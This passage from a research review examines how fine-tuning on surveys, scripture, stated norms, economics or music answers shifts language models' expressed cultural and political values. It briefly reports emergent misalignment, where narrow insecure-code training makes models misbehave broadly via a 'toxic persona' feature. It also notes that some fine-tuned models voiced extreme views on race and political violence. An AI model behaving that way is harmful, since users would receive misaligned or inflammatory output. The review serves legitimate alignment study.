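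Adilazuarda and colleagues object that people's stated attitudes often differ from their behaviour. This is a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its survey answers. It matters less for claims about expressed values, since the human survey answers are stated attitudes too.

### Checks to add

Liu and colleagues could take the most useful first steps using only the answers they have already collected. They could count refusals and unusable answers for each training set, country and question, then recalculate accuracy on the questions that both the trained and the untrained model answered. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* is a good example of such reporting. It separates refusals from empty replies, and it doesn't count a number as an answer if the model also declines the question.

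The researchers could use the same data to report the spread of answers within each country next to the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes also checking whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's answers. For example, if people who value obedience in children also tend to consider religion important, the model's answers should follow that pattern across personas.

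Other checks require new answers from the models. The first is to ask the 44 questions without a persona or a country. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measure a model's default answers separately from its ability to adopt a stated view. They trained three models to favour one side of a value disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions under neutral prompts. As training continued, they became less able to answer from the other side on request.

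Open-ended tasks matter because multiple-choice answers can mislead. When instructed to choose the opposing side's option, some of Dierking and colleagues' models no longer did, yet they could still argue for that side in their own words. For CLCA, researchers could put dilemmas to large samples of people in the five countries and compare the models' choices with theirs. They could also ask each model how a junior researcher in Germany should tell a professor that a plan is flawed. German raters would judge how well the advice fits the way people around them behave, without knowing which model wrote which reply. If training on social conversations changed more than a model's questionnaire answers, the raters should prefer its advice to that of the model trained on factual role-play.

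## Repeating the test with encyclopaedias, scripture, news and stated norms

Liu and colleagues found that training their model on conversations based on Wikipedia's pages about national cultures barely changed its average survey score, but this was one training run on one small set of text. Other researchers have trained models on plain Wikipedia sentences, the Bible, the Quran, news articles, survey answers and lists of norms. None of them also trained a model on social conversations, so their experiments can't show which kind of text works better. They do show whether text without social interaction can change a model's answers, and in some cases whether the answers move towards those of a particular country.

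### Wikipedia sentences, scripture and news

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested mT5, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in text from about a hundred languages. They turned World Values Survey questions into 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", and compared the probabilities the model gave to "important" and "unimportant". The likelier word counts as the model's answer. They ran the test in 13 languages, including Greek and Tagalog, each standing for one country. They used no persona prompts, so the test measures the model's default answers in each language.

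They then trained the model on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They also used English news articles from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News. Training on Wikipedia text or news changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the training text and the test language. Training on scripture changed between 9% and 43%. Of the three news sources, Reuters, which they treat as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers. Using 10,000 sentences of scripture instead of 2,000 usually changed more answers, but sometimes fewer.

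Even the lowest figure, 7%, is about 17 of the 237 answers, so text of this kind does change a model's expressed values. The changes were also much larger than one would expect from Liu and colleagues' average score for their Wiki control. One reason may be the amount of training. If each sentence counts as one example, training on 2,000 sentences updated mT5's weights about 1,000 times, while the Wiki control probably involved at most 150 updates. Another may be that Choenni and colleagues counted every changed answer, whereas Liu and colleagues report only an average.

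This result is consistent with the claim that facts don't move a model's values towards a chosen culture. Choenni and colleagues did not choose their sentences to teach the model about Germany or Vietnam, and the answers moved in no consistent direction. To measure direction, they calculated the correlation between the model's answers and those of people in four countries, before and after training. A correlation of 1 means the model and the people rank the questions in the same order. The table shows how training changed the correlations for questions in German, averaged over the four training languages.

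| Country used for comparison | Change after the Bible | Change after the Quran |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Pakistan | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Serbia | +0.26 | +0.03 |
| Vietnam | −0.18 | −0.24 |

After the model was trained on the Bible, its answers in German moved towards German opinion, but more than twice as far towards Serbian opinion. Its answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese moved away from opinion in Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam respectively, whichever scripture it was trained on. Across all 13 languages and four countries, 55 of the 104 correlations rose and 43 fell. Random changes would produce a similar split, although Choenni and colleagues describe the changes as mostly improvements.

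Choenni and colleagues also looked for the sentences that caused the changes, using a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given answer. If a Bible verse changes an answer because of its meaning, its Korean and Russian translations should both be among the most influential examples when the two training runs produce the same change. Fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause, which agrees with the arithmetic controls in the main study.

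Scripture isn't a pure test of facts either, because it contains commandments, which state norms, and many stories in which people argue, bargain and forgive. It changed only slightly more answers than the Wikipedia sentences did, although the researchers had expected its moral teaching to have a larger effect.

### Training on survey answers

The most direct way to give a model a culture's values is to train it on how people from that culture answered a survey. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4 reword them to produce about 500 more training examples. Each example pairs a question with the average answer in one of nine cultures. For instance, the model for Arabic culture is trained to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, while the one for English-speaking culture is trained to disagree.

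The researchers tested these models by asking them to label texts in each culture's language, mostly as offensive, hateful or biased, rather than to answer other survey questions. The trained models scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5, the model they were trained from. Adding information about each culture from Wikipedia to GPT-3.5's prompt barely helped, since the trained models were still 7.94% ahead. General cultural description again did little, though here the model read it without training on it.

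The CultureLLM models usually gave a clear verdict, which may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often discussed a text from several angles, or replied that it could not judge the writer's intentions without context.

Ziaei did test survey training on survey questions, using 15 for training and six others for the test. Training on people's answers raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters from 38.4% to 52.9% and moved its distribution of answers closer to people's. So opinions stated as survey answers, with no conversation around them, can improve a model's answers to questions not seen in training.

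It is less clear that the model learned anything about particular countries. Always choosing the most common answer to each question across all 12 countries would be right 52.6% of the time, about as often as the trained Qwen model. The larger Llama model did better, at 57.9%, but choosing each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time.

### Adding Wikipedia and example situations

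Adilazuarda and colleagues started with CultureLLM's survey data and tested whether richer text would help. They trained each culture's adapter on survey answers, Wikipedia articles, a dataset called NormAd, or a mixture. The main test was again detecting offensive text, a judgement that may depend on values, rather than answering a values survey. An adapter could improve by learning Korean insults without learning what Koreans consider important. A few of the test sets are for spam detection.

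NormAd combines background on etiquette (e.g. showing the sole of one's shoe is impolite in Egypt), general values (e.g. a relaxed approach to time among friends in Spain) and short stories. In one story set in the United Kingdom, Elena texts Tom to check that it's a good time to visit, then asks whether she needs to leave by a certain time. The text includes a question about whether her behaviour was socially acceptable and an explanation of the answer.

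C-DIST compares each adapter's result on its own culture with the best result any adapter achieved on that culture. Suppose there are only two adapters, with these invented scores.

| | Korean texts | German texts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 60 | 80 |
| German adapter | 50 | 60 |

The Korean adapter has the best score on Korean texts, 60, so its ratio is 60/60, or 1. The German adapter scores 60 on German texts, where the Korean one scores 80, so its ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.875.

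The real scores were as follows.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised the score by 0.13 for Llama but only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia instead raised it slightly for Llama and lowered it slightly for the other two. The mixture of all three sources did worst, or tied for worst, with every model, which is hard to explain if each source contributes its own cultural information. The published paper gives these figures as averages over three seeds that varied by less than 0.02. An earlier version listed the same figures but mentioned only one seed, so the true variation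 is uncertain.

C-DIST can't distinguish specialised adapters from identical ones, so it helps to make the same calculation for the adapters' results on other cultures. This is possible for three of the training sets, for which Adilazuarda and colleagues list every Llama adapter's result on every culture.

| Training data | Average ratio, own culture | Average ratio, other cultures | Cultures on which their own adapter did best |
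|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1 of 10 |

With Wikipedia, the adapters did no better on their own cultures than on others, so the small rise in C-DIST reflects the adapters becoming more alike. With NormAd, they did 0.08 better on their own cultures, twice the lead after survey training alone. This is the experiment's best evidence that the text taught the model something specific to a culture, but it is weak because another culture's adapter still did best for nine of the ten cultures.

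The comparison also favoured NormAd over Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles contain about 87,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, while NormAd contains about 390,000. Some articles were also about the wrong country. The Portuguese adapter was meant to represent Brazil but was trained on "Culture of Portugal", and the Spanish one, for Argentina and Mexico, was trained on "Culture of Spain". Finally, asking whether Elena behaved acceptably, as NormAd does, is much like asking whether a sentence is offensive, so practice at judging conduct might help with the test whatever the culture.

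### Invalid answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues counted how often a model's reply contained no usable answer. Before training, some of Llama's unusable replies just repeated the question. After survey training, the share of unusable replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8% for Llama, from 11.8% to zero for Gemma, and from 6.8% to zero for Qwen. The researchers conclude that survey training made the models better at following instructions but did not necessarily improve their grasp of cultural values.

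The models' F1 scores for detecting offensive texts support this reading. F1 is higher when a model catches more offensive texts and raises fewer false alarms.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey answers | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |

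After survey training, all three models gave more usable answers but scored slightly lower, which suggests the usable answers had become less accurate. None of the training sets raised Gemma or Qwen above its untrained score. Only Llama, which started lowest, clearly benefited from Wikipedia and NormAd.

The difference in invalid answers is too small to explain why NormAd helped Llama more than Wikipedia did. With survey answers and Wikipedia, 9.7% of Llama's replies were invalid and its F1 score was 31.2. With survey answers and NormAd, 8.9% were invalid and the score was 40.9. In this case at least, the score depended on the content of the text, its amount or its resemblance to the test, and not only on whether the replies were in a valid format.

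The format can dominate a score, however. After training on only NormAd's stories about etiquette, Llama's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell from 45 to 20. But 72% of its replies to that test were invalid, so the drop does not by itself show that the model lost academic knowledge.

### Stating norms in the prompt

Neither scripture nor NormAd shows what norm statements do on their own to survey answers. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, come closer. They worked with three models that write out their reasoning before answering, and had the models themselves write down the cultural norms of 18 countries. The researchers then added the norms to the prompt, told the model it was a person from that country, and asked it World Values Survey questions. They compared each answer with the most common one among people there:

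Score = 100 × (1 − √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)² ) / D)

Here aᵢ is the number assigned to the most common human answer to question i, rᵢ is the number assigned to the model's answer, and D is the largest possible distance. A model that always chose the most common human answer would score 100.

The models wrote the norms from three kinds of input. In the first, they received only a country and a topic, such as religious values. In the second, they also saw the most common answers to five survey questions on that topic. In the third, they saw all the answers to those questions, ranked by popularity. The test used the remaining questions. For comparison, the researchers also put the five questions and answers into the prompt without turning them into norms.

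| Added to the prompt | R1-Qwen 7B | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Norms from the topic alone | −0.03 | +0.64 | +0.85 |
| Norms from the most common answers | +0.44 | +1.67 | +2.69 |
| Norms from ranked answers | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.39 |
| Survey questions and answers | −0.84 | −2.08 | +1.66 |

Norms based on the most common answers helped all three models, and the improvement was statistically significant for the two larger ones. They also worked better than the survey answers the models had derived them from, so stating an opinion as a general sentence helps somewhat in itself. The effect is small. The largest model gained 2.69 points, which reduced its distance from the human answers by about 8%. Llama 3.1 8B, the main study's usual student, gained 1.14 points from norms written by the largest model.

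When the models had to rely on what they already knew about a country, the gain was less than one point, so most of the benefit came from the survey information in the norms. Many of these norms also have little to do with conduct. One American example, that most people believe in life after death, is a survey result written as a sentence. Learning it should help a model answer other questions about religion, but a model told that junior researchers speak humbly to senior ones would have to infer much more.

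### Training on reasoning about norms

Wang and colleagues also wanted the largest model to use norms when the prompt didn't include them. They gave it a survey question, the most common answer and the matching norm, and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the norm from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning, using 65 questions per country.

| Training of R1-Qwen 14B | Score |
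|---|---|
| None | 65.55 |
| Survey answers | 65.99 |
| Survey answers with reasoning | 66.20 |
| Survey answers with reasoning based on norms | 66.73 |
| The same, then training to prefer correct over incorrect replies | 66.90 |

The best comparison is between the two kinds of reasoning, because the models learned from the same questions and answers, and in that comparison the norms added 0.53 points. The last version scored 1.35 points above the untrained model, but it had an extra stage of training that the model without norms lacked.

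In one published example, the model was asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. The untrained model answered no, giving compassion as the reason. The final version answered yes, the majority's answer, on the grounds that American norms emphasise health, safety and community well-being.

Training on stated norms moved the model's answers slightly towards those of the target countries, even though the training data contained no characters with goals and no one acting out a norm. This is evidence against the strict claim that a model's answers can move towards a culture only if it trains on social interaction. It doesn't contradict the main study's result for intent notes alone, which was only a weak test of stated norms. The two experiments also score answers differently, so comparing a gain of 0.53 points with a fall of 0.09 in KL divergence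 can't show which method is stronger.

### Which kinds of content moved the answers

Sorting the experiments by what the text was about gives a clearer pattern than sorting them by whether it was factual.

| Content | Example | Effect on answers to a values survey |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Kung Pao chicken | Slightly further from the target countries |
| General description of a culture | Wikipedia's "Culture of Germany" | No average change |
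| Text not chosen for any culture | Wikipedia sentences, scripture, news | Many changes, no consistent direction |
| What people believe or expect | Most Americans believe in life after death | Slightly closer to the target countries |
| Norms shown in situations | Elena's visit to Tom | Not measured |

Text moved models' answers towards a country's more reliably when it was closer to the survey questions. This would explain why facts about food fail to move the answers, even if models don't need social interaction to learn values. A recipe has little bearing on a question about obedience, whatever form the recipe is in.

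Facts that bear more directly on a value might work better. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes training models on documents that each trace back to a real research paper, without giving them a list of values to adopt. The researchers report that this made several families of models more concerned with the welfare of people, the biosphere and AI systems. They included a control with the same amount of neutral text, so further training alone is unlikely to explain the effect. They targeted attitudes they had chosen, not the opinions of a country, and they caution that good scores on their tests don't show how deep the change goes.

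General descriptions may also fail because the model already has the information. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of values in the Middle East and North Africa, reports that language models represent the region's values before any fine-tuning. It also reports that this information survives instruction tuning, but that later training on people's preferences keeps it out of the models' answers. If so, another article about Algerian culture would add little. Training would instead have to bring the existing information into the model's answers, and both conversations and survey answers might do that.

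Situations are the largest gap in the table, and there is reason to think they contain information that general statements lack. Yao and colleagues had people in four Asian countries fill in a values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in particular dilemmas. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a dilemma only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic, with conformity ahead of independence on law and rights but far behind it on personal life choices. Both a model trained on general statements and a survey that asks only about values in general would miss these differences. Training on situations such as Elena's visit could therefore teach a model more about a culture than its survey score would show.

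## Cases where narrow data without social interaction changes values

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers about tax policy or country music changed its views on distant subjects such as prisons and health. The training data contains no characters with goals, and no conversation beyond one question and one reply. This result contrasts with the experiments on encyclopaedias and stated norms, which suggested that text changes a model's values more reliably the closer it is to the survey questions.

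### Economics and musical taste

The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, answered each question three times, as an economist who stresses market failures, as one who stresses government failures, and as a balanced textbook. The researchers instructed it not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, without a system prompt describing the speaker.

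A second dataset has two sets of answers to 100 short questions about musical taste. When the choice is between country music and hip-hop, one set favors country because its storytelling feels real, and the other favors hip-hop because it is more inventive. The answers don't mention politics, but some express more than musical taste, such as one recommending that children listen to songs whose lyrics aren't "filthy".

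To see how far the effect spread, Graham and colleagues asked open questions in ten categories, including criminal justice, health and education, and collected five replies to each. GPT-4.1 acted as judge and gave each reply a score from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift score for a question p in category k is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

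where s̄ is the average score of a model's replies. If the original model averages 0.60 on a question about prisons and the fine-tuned one averages 0.35, the shift is −0.25, a move to the right.

Training on left-leaning economics moved the model an average of 0.168 to the left, and training on right-leaning economics moved it 0.186 to the right. The original model averaged about 0.58, so the right-leaning training took it past the neutral point of 0.50 to roughly 0.39. Training on musical preferences had similar effects. Over the ten categories, the preference for country music moved the model 0.22 to the right, and the preference for hip-hop moved it 0.15 to the left. Answers to questions about hobbies, which served as a control, barely changed after the economics training. Some of the fine-tuned models also expressed extreme views on race or political violence, mostly in reply to leading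 questions.

A model may be unreliable when scoring replies from related models, so the researchers had three other models score the same replies. The shifts correlated at 0.98 or more across judges. They also replaced the judge with 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, presented in both orders. The table gives the results for economics. Its judged shifts come from a separate calculation over the ten categories, in which both main effects are 0.20.

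| Training data | Judged shift | Left-leaning options chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | 86% |
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | 42% |
| Balanced | −0.05 | 59% |
| Left-leaning, assistant tone | +0.16 | 83% |
| Right-leaning, assistant tone | −0.13 | 33% |
| Balanced, assistant tone | −0.02 | 66% |

The balanced answers also moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications for GPT-4.1. But the original model leans left, so a model that had only learned to write like a neutral textbook would also appear to move right. On either reading, the effect of the right-leaning content should be measured from the balanced version, which makes it about 0.15 instead of 0.20.

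Claude rewrote the same arguments in the plain, conversational tone of an assistant. With these versions, the judge scored smaller shifts, and the reduction was largest for the right-leaning model. In the forced choices, however, that model shifted more with the assistant's tone than with the academic one. The judge may therefore have scored some of a conservative economist's style as ideology, and that style can't appear when the model only picks a letter.

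Perhaps GPT-4.1 already associates market economics with conservative views, and a few examples are enough to shift its answers. To test this, the researchers gave the original model five of the training questions with their answers, presented them as its own earlier replies, and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. They call this the few-shot baseline, and they call any additional shift from fine-tuning "amplification". On new economics questions, the five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, left-leaning examples moved the model by about 0.15, or three quarters of the fine-tuned shift, but right-leaning examples moved it by only 0.01.

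Such prompting doesn't reliably predict the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model, although Graham and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to do so. They also fine-tuned a model on answers expressing the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. Training on the full set moved the model 0.03 to the right, while putting five of the answers in the original model's prompt moved it 0.11 to the left.

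The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.087 and right-leaning economics by −0.039, but balanced economics moved it further right, by −0.060. The judge's scores therefore provide no evidence that the right-leaning content pushed Gemma to the right. In the forced choices, however, Gemma picked the left-leaning option less often after right-leaning training (21%) than after balanced training (32%). Lighter training may explain some of the difference between the models. Gemma's adapters received about 100 weight updates and GPT-4.1 about 800, and a larger adapter and more passes through the data both increased Gemma's shift.

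Adding general data also weakened the effect. When the researchers added 200 everyday and programming questions, answered by the original GPT-4.1, to the 200 economics ones, the leftward shift fell to 0.10 but stayed significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift fell to 0.02 and stayed significant in two. The researchers suggest that the general data weakened the rightward shift more because right-leaning training goes against the model's existing lean.

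### Sports teams

Training a model on a preference doesn't always move it in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and the other on 99 answers naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

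Each model then rated nine political matters from 0 to 9, including gay marriage, gun rights and the two main parties. Terry recorded the probability of each number instead of sampling a reply. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained models spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of their ratings shifted by several points. But the two trained models gave similar ratings, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. For example, both supported gun rights more than the original model did, but also supported abortion.

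Terry offers two explanations unrelated to regions. The original model usually responds that it has no opinions, and the training may have taught it to express some. The trained models may also have become less coherent, so that the wider spread is partly noise. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, their answers sometimes contradicted the rating or were about something else.

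The format of the data may be a third reason. The data gives about a hundred different answers to a question about a favourite team, which no real fan would do. A model that learns to pick short answers from a wide range might do the same when asked for a number. Terry's result is good evidence that narrow training changes expressed values, but it doesn't support the idea that those values follow the content of the training data.

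### The inferred speaker

The leading explanation for the economics and music results is that the model infers what kind of person would write such answers, then replies as that person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A model that infers a persona from the start of a text can better predict the rest, so training on billions of documents rewards this inference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects the helpful assistant from the many characters a model has learned to simulate, and refines it.

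Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics could change the character the model plays from a neutral assistant to a free-market economist. That single change would make all 200 answers more likely. If someone then asked about prisons, the model would give the views that such economists tend to express in the text it learned from.

The idea can be written as two formulas:

P(answer | text) = Σₛ P(answer | s) × P(s | text)

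P(s | text) ∝ P(text | s) × P(s)

Here s is a kind of speaker. Suppose there are only two kinds, equally likely at first. A traditional speaker calls obedience important 80% of the time and a liberal one 30% of the time, so the model gives that answer 55% of the time. If the traditional speaker is four times as likely as the liberal one to produce the training text, the traditional speaker's probability rises to 80% and the model calls obedience important 70% of the time. If both are equally likely to produce the text, these probabilities stay the same. The calculation shows what the explanation predicts, although fine-tuning doesn't literally perform it.

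Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless first-person facts about a historical figure's life without naming the person. The model almost never took on the figure's identity when the prompt contained four facts, but did so about half the time with 32. This happened mostly with famous figures and never with some obscure ones. Plain facts can therefore lead a model to adopt an identity if they point to someone it already knows. However, the facts were given in a prompt, not through training, and they barely changed which statements the model represented internally as true.

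Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, for instance that they are incapable. Ten models trained on such reactions chose replies that expressed the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often in parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. Training on neutral replies didn't reproduce this. The study also varied who appeared to be speaking in the training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 22.0 points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet.

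The speaker clearly mattered, but the worksheet still produced half of the effect. A model that had only learned which character to play would be unlikely to adopt Sam's outlook. The models also judged Jordan, who was absent from the training text, much as they judged themselves and Sam. They seem to have learned a general way of judging people as well as a role. Beliefs about one's own worth are not cultural values, so the result supports the mechanism more than its application to culture.

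### What is still missing

Graham and colleagues say that the cause of their effect "remains unanswered". Their evidence for an inferred speaker is an interpretation of the replies. For example, the lover of classical music sounded conservative on questions where a stern professor might, but moved left on the environment. This pattern is hard to explain as a simple shift left or right, but it is easy to come up with a character that fits the answers after seeing them.

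Researchers have stronger evidence for a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data such as insecure computer code makes a model misbehave in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Nobody has yet reported a similar feature in the economics or music models. A researcher could look for a direction in the right-leaning model's activity that represents its speaker. If the explanation is correct, removing that direction should return the model's views on prisons to normal, and adding it to a model that was never trained on the economics answers should move that model to the right. Wu and colleagues ran the second test for beliefs about the self, and adding a single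 direction reproduced 30% to 60% of the effect.

Such a test would also have to rule out the possibility that the model's views change without it inferring a speaker. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "general political neurons", which influence a model's stance on every political topic, and others that affect only one topic. If economics training changes the general neurons, views on prisons will change too, whatever speaker the model infers. The two explanations predict different results for a speaker with an unusual mix of views, such as someone who favours high taxes and strict religious observance. A model that infers speakers should be able to learn this mix from a few of the person's opinions and extend it to new topics, which a model that only moves left or right on a single political scale could not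 do.

Some of the effect may come from word association, a cruder cause than either explanation. Graham and colleagues asked their models whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 45% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49% and the left-leaning one 36%. Conservative economists presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so word association must explain these differences.

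### How far this counts against the need for social interaction

These experiments refute the broad claim that a model's values change only through social interaction. Two hundred separate answers about economics were enough to change them, and the researchers asked their test questions without assigning the model a persona. The main study did not measure how models answer without a persona.

A change in a model's values doesn't necessarily bring them closer to those of a real group of people. Graham and colleagues also tested their models on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They scored how close each model's answers were to those of Democrats and Republicans, with 1 meaning identical answers.

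| Training data | Closeness to Democrats | Closeness to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 |
| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Left-leaning music | 0.696 | 0.620 |
| Right-leaning music | 0.619 | 0.677 |

On this test, narrow data moved the model at most slightly towards a real group. The left-leaning models moved away from both parties, and further from Republicans than from Democrats. Right-leaning economics data brought the model 0.041 closer to Republicans, but balanced economics data brought it 0.028 closer, so the right-leaning content accounts for only 0.013. The preference for country music brought the model 0.015 closer to Republicans and moved it 0.090 away from Democrats.

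The shifts were much larger on the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education that compares a user's views on 38 policies with the parties' published positions. The original model agreed most with the Greens. Training on the preference for country music raised its agreement with the AfD, the rightmost party in the German parliament, from 24% to 89%. Training on right-leaning economics in an assistant's tone raised its agreement with another party, the FDP, from 49% to 77%. Narrow data can therefore move a model much closer to a party's positions, even in another country. But the Wahl-O-Mat uses parties' positions rather than people's survey answers, and neither test shows whether a model moves towards the people of one country more than those of another, which the main study's method is meant to measure.

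The results are also compatible with the failure of CK_Roleplaying, the factual role-play about dishes and festivals. The economics answers express an opinion, unlike a description of a festival. Music is a topic in both datasets, but the role-play characters share facts about a kind of music, while someone in the data of Graham and colleagues prefers one kind to another. Closeness to the survey questions therefore can't fully explain which texts change values. What speakers reveal about themselves seems to matter too.

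Liu and colleagues' test gave facts little chance to work in this way. Their factual role-play specifies who is speaking, and their survey prompts specify who is answering, so the student doesn't need to infer either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that specifying the speaker also limits how widely what a model learns will spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained 120 models to show habits such as mentioning goblins or praising the user before solving a problem, each under one of 15 system prompts. The further a prompt took the model from its default character, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. None of the habits was a value, but the finding suggests that answers trained without a role, like those about economics, should spread more widely than lines spoken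 as a security guard in Suzhou.

### A test with cultural facts

If the inferred-speaker explanation is correct, cultural facts should change a model's values only when they signal who is speaking. A traditional person and a liberal one are about equally likely to write a sentence about the date of a festival. P(text | s) in the formula is therefore about the same for both, and the sentence should not change the model's answer about obedience.

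Graham and colleagues came close to testing this with food safety. Claude answered 100 questions accurately in the voice of a scientist, then again in the voice of a wellness magazine. The content was supposed to stay the same. A judge scored models trained on each set of answers from scientific (0) to credulous (1). On religion and spirituality, training on the wellness answers raised the score by 0.44, while training on the scientist's answers lowered it by 0.12. Much of this is only a change in writing style, since the wellness answers also shifted the score on hobbies by 0.27. But the model trained on them also corrected users' dangerous health beliefs less firmly, scoring 0.58 for firmness compared with 0.74 for the original model.

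For culture, a researcher could take several hundred facts about one country's customs and write each of them in four voices.

| Voice | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | The festival begins with a procession to the church. |
| Insider | We begin with the procession to the church. |
| Traditional insider | We begin with the procession to the church, as we should. |
| Ironic insider | We begin, inevitably, with a procession to the church. |

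The researcher would train a separate adapter on each version, with the same number of weight updates, several random seeds and no description of the speaker. Before training, people from the country would read samples and guess how each writer would answer the survey. Their guesses would measure how strong the signal is without relying on the model. After training, the researcher would ask each adapted model the survey questions without a persona prompt, because such a prompt could hide a change in the model's default persona.

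The traditional and ironic adapters should diverge on questions about religion and obedience, although they have learned the same facts. The encyclopaedia adapter should hardly change. If the first two end up alike, as Terry's coastal and Southern models did, the explanation fails for this kind of data.

The traditional version isn't purely factual, because "as we should" is a small judgement. A stricter test would keep every sentence neutral and vary only which facts the speaker chooses to mention. One set might mention fasting rules and saints' days, and the other beer tents and concerts. Each sentence would reveal little about the speaker, but many together would reveal more. If each sentence is 1.2 times as likely to come from the traditional speaker in the earlier example as from the liberal one, ten independent sentences make the traditional speaker about six times as likely, and the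 model's answer on obedience rises from 55% to 73%.

Researchers could also compare the same facts with the conversation arm of the improved design, in which two people settle a disagreement and no notes explain the norms. If a well-chosen list of facts moved the answers as far towards the country's survey results as those conversations did, the conversations might work because of what they reveal about the speakers. In that case, a model could learn as much from one person talking about a festival.

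## Testing whether the model must take part in the exchange

The student model in the main study only reads finished transcripts. Liu and colleagues describe it as a weaker model that adapts by observing "expert" behaviour. It never gets a reaction to its own replies, so if it would have answered a senior researcher rudely, it doesn't see that person take offence. Even if social conversations clearly outperformed cultural facts, the result would show only that a model can learn from a record of social interaction.

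A model can encounter a conversation under three conditions:

- Reading: it learns from conversations between others, as in CLCA.
- Taking part: it writes one side of the conversation, and a partner responds to what it wrote.
- Taking part with consequences: the outcome also changes something the model carries into later conversations, either notes in an external memory or its own weights.

### Learning a partner's norms

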